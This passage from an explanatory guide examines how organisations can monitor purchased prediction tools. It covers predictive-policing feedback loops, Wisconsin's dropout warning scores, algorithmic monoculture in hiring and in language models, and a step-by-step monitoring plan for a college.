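The proposed correction is to discard records of discovered offences more often in places where police patrol more often. In the example, A gets 60% of the patrols, so the police keep each record from A with a probability of 40% and each record from B with a probability of 60%. Of the next 100 records, they keep about 24 from A (40% of 60) and 24 from B (60% of 40). The totals become 84 and 64, and A's share falls to 57%. In the long run it approaches 50%. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from places they patrol more often.

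A buyer can do this without the vendor's help, because the correction changes only the data that go into the software. But the police need a record of where patrols went, which an ordinary crime database may not include. The correction also assumes that patrols and residents in every district record offences at the true rate. If officers are quicker to record minor offences in one district, the correction will not remove that bias.

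### What happened in real cities

The evidence from real deployments is mixed and mostly concerns other questions. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two parts of Atlanta that tried PredPol in 2013 and rose elsewhere in the city. But a randomized trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The most favourable study, published in 2015, reported modest reductions in crime, but several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

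In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, either a human analyst or an algorithm chose the places to patrol. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no increase in racial bias in arrests when the algorithm chose. This is useful evidence about replacing an analyst with an algorithm. It doesn't show that either sent patrols to the right places, and a short trial could miss a feedback loop that takes years to develop. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the 2015 study.

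*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news site The Markup that found American neighbourhoods that were not mostly white often received far more predictions. This shows where the software directed attention, but not how much of the difference came from feedback. In a simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found predictive software fairer and more accurate than ordinary hot-spot policing, although its bias usually grew faster. A city that tested the two methods only at the start could therefore choose the one whose bias grows faster.

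Measuring a feedback loop directly requires records of each recommendation, how people responded, and how the vendor then retrained the model. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) notes that existing studies mostly lack such data. The patrol loop therefore has much stronger support from theory and simulation than from field data.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System that predicts whether students will finish high school on time. The state built the system itself, but the schools that receive its scores are in much the same position as a vendor's customers. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade.

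The predictions sorted students fairly well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just above and just below a cut-off. These students had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label. Being labeled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a great deal or not at all. The effect was still uncertain when the analysis was restricted to schools that actively used the system.

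A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. However, the method measures only the label's effect on students near the cut-off, so it would miss any benefit that reached students on both sides of it, such as a school hiring another counselor after seeing its scores. Earlier randomized trials of similar systems were no more encouraging. One, covering 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

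The system's errors also differed by race. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80%, it predicted a rate of about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have chosen students just as well without individual scores. Within a school, information about individual students added little to information about their school and district, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They assume that help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools would also be a more practical way for the state to raise graduation rates. He and his colleagues warn against applying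 the result to places with very different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

### Why the effect needs its own measurement

An accurate forecast does not tell an organization what will happen if it acts. Liu and colleagues write *Y*(1) for a person's outcome if the organization acts and *Y*(0) for the outcome if it doesn't. The effect of acting on people with characteristics *X* is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*]

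A risk score normally estimates only what will happen without help, or under whatever mixture of help and neglect produced the old records.

Suppose a college has one place left on a tutoring course. Ana has a 40% chance of graduating without it and 42% with it, while Ben has a 60% chance without it and 80% with it. An accurate risk score ranks Ana first, but the course would raise Ben's chance of graduating by ten times as many percentage points. The college might still choose Ana because it wants to help whoever is worst off, which Liu and colleagues accept as a legitimate aim. It should make that choice deliberately, which requires knowing how much the course helps each kind of student.

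Even a good prediction has no effect if staff ignore it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether judges would see a defendant's risk score before setting bail. Over 30 months, seeing the score made little difference to the judges' decisions overall, so it had little chance of changing what defendants did afterwards. By contrast, data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. That trial tested the advising and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

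Random assignment gives the clearest answer, but a judge who sees scores in only some cases may pay them less attention than one who always sees them, so it can be better to randomize whole courts or staff members instead of individual cases. An organization that can't randomize can compare people on either side of a cut-off, as in the Wisconsin study. Comparing results before and after the launch is usually weaker, because new funding, staff or policies often arrive at the same time.

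### The same person refused everywhere

A buyer cannot detect some harms by monitoring only its own system. If five employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, about 1% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, 40% are rejected everywhere. Each employer still rejects 40% of its applicants, so its own monitoring would show nothing unusual.

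Researchers call this dependence on one algorithm, or several similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who share an algorithm can hire weaker recruits than if they had used independent methods, even when each of those methods is less accurate. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss to errors that the users share.

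For example, suppose two firms take turns hiring from three applicants, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A shared tool ranks the applicants correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order the other 20%. When it is right, the firms hire the best two, worth 12 in total. When it is wrong, they hire the worst two, worth 2, so the average is 10. Suppose instead that each firm has its own method, which is right 70% of the time and otherwise reverses the order, and that the two methods err independently. Both are right 49% of the time, and the firms hire workers worth 12. Exactly one is right 42% of the time, and that firm hires the best applicant while the other hires the worst, for a total of 10. Both are wrong 9% of the time, for a total of 2. The average is 10.26, higher than with the more accurate shared tool.

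*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured shared rejections at one vendor, pymetrics, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The model was therefore optimized for resemblance to the employer's existing staff. Pymetrics saved the results for up to 330 days, so a person who applied for several jobs usually had the same results each time. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

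Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of getting no recommendations to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even the least successful of the 939 applicants in the simulation would have received recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything.

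The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. But the economists had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and several employers may correctly reject the same weak one, so some of the excess at pymetrics could reflect differences between applicants rather than shared mistakes.

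The vendor's overall figures also obscured racial differences within individual positions. Across all positions, the system recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may investigate when this ratio is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. An employer should therefore ask for results for its own jobs.

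### Shared errors in language models

Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem if their products are built on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

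In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from different developers choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They called an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of applicants when the models had only been trained to predict text, and to 17.3% after further training. The further training also led the models to give more weight to skills, degrees and job history, which should help an employer choose well but also leads the models to reject the same people.

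Older applicants had the highest exclusion rate, at 20.1% for those whose graduation dates implied they were over 45, compared with 14.5% for those under 35. The models were fairly small, had public weights, and were given short profiles instead of full CVs, so the rates in commercial hiring may differ.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely, and treats its effect on the supply of information as a stronger objection. If every lender refuses the same people, no lender finds out which of them would have repaid, and the next model is trained without that information. A buyer can reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of borderline cases, or by having staff review some rejected applications without seeing the score. But finding out whether the same people are refused everywhere requires combining records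 from many buyers, which usually only a regulator or the vendor can do.

### A monitoring plan

Monitoring should begin before staff see the first score, because some of the necessary data can't be recovered later. This applies, for example, to a college that has bought a dropout score.

First, the college records its real goal separately from the vendor's target. If it wants students to learn and graduate, it should track credits and degrees earned as well as whether students return next term. It should also contact a random sample of students who were not flagged. Otherwise its records of who needed help will come mostly from the students it chose to look at, just as the police records came mostly from where police chose to look.

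It also needs a comparison group. It can help all the students at highest risk and use a lottery to assign the remaining places among those near the cut-off. If there are too few places for everyone, the lottery does not reduce the amount of help available. The group has to be large enough, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in an outcome with a rate of *p*, each group needs roughly

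16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people. For a rise of 5 percentage points from a graduation rate of 70%, this is about 1,340 students in each group. A small college would have to combine several years or work with other colleges that use the same product.

Every year, the college should compare how students from different groups with the same score fare on the outcome it actually wants to improve, as researchers did with the health score that predicted costs. If the college has been helping flagged students, it should compare only students who did not get help, or account for the help in its analysis.

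Staff should log each score, what they did in response, and their reason whenever they override a recommendation. For example, if students whom advisers added to the list need help as often as those the model flagged, the advisers have useful information that is missing from the model. The log also shows whether the organization is using the scores for their original purpose. The researchers who created Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which predicted who might be involved in violence, wanted to offer those people social services, but Liu and colleagues report that police used it more for arrests.

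The notice-of-change clause in the contract gives the college time to test each vendor update. The college should run the old and new versions on the same set of past students and count how many students in each group move across the cut-off.

Finally, the college should decide in advance what result will end its use of the product. It might stop if graduation has not risen by at least 3 points after three years, or immediately if the score starts to miss many more struggling students in one group. It also needs a rule for unclear evidence. Wisconsin's estimate was compatible with both a small loss and a large gain, so a rule that required proof of failure would have kept the system running indefinitely. It is safer to end use on a fixed date unless the college can show a benefit, and to set the contract's exit clause to the same date.
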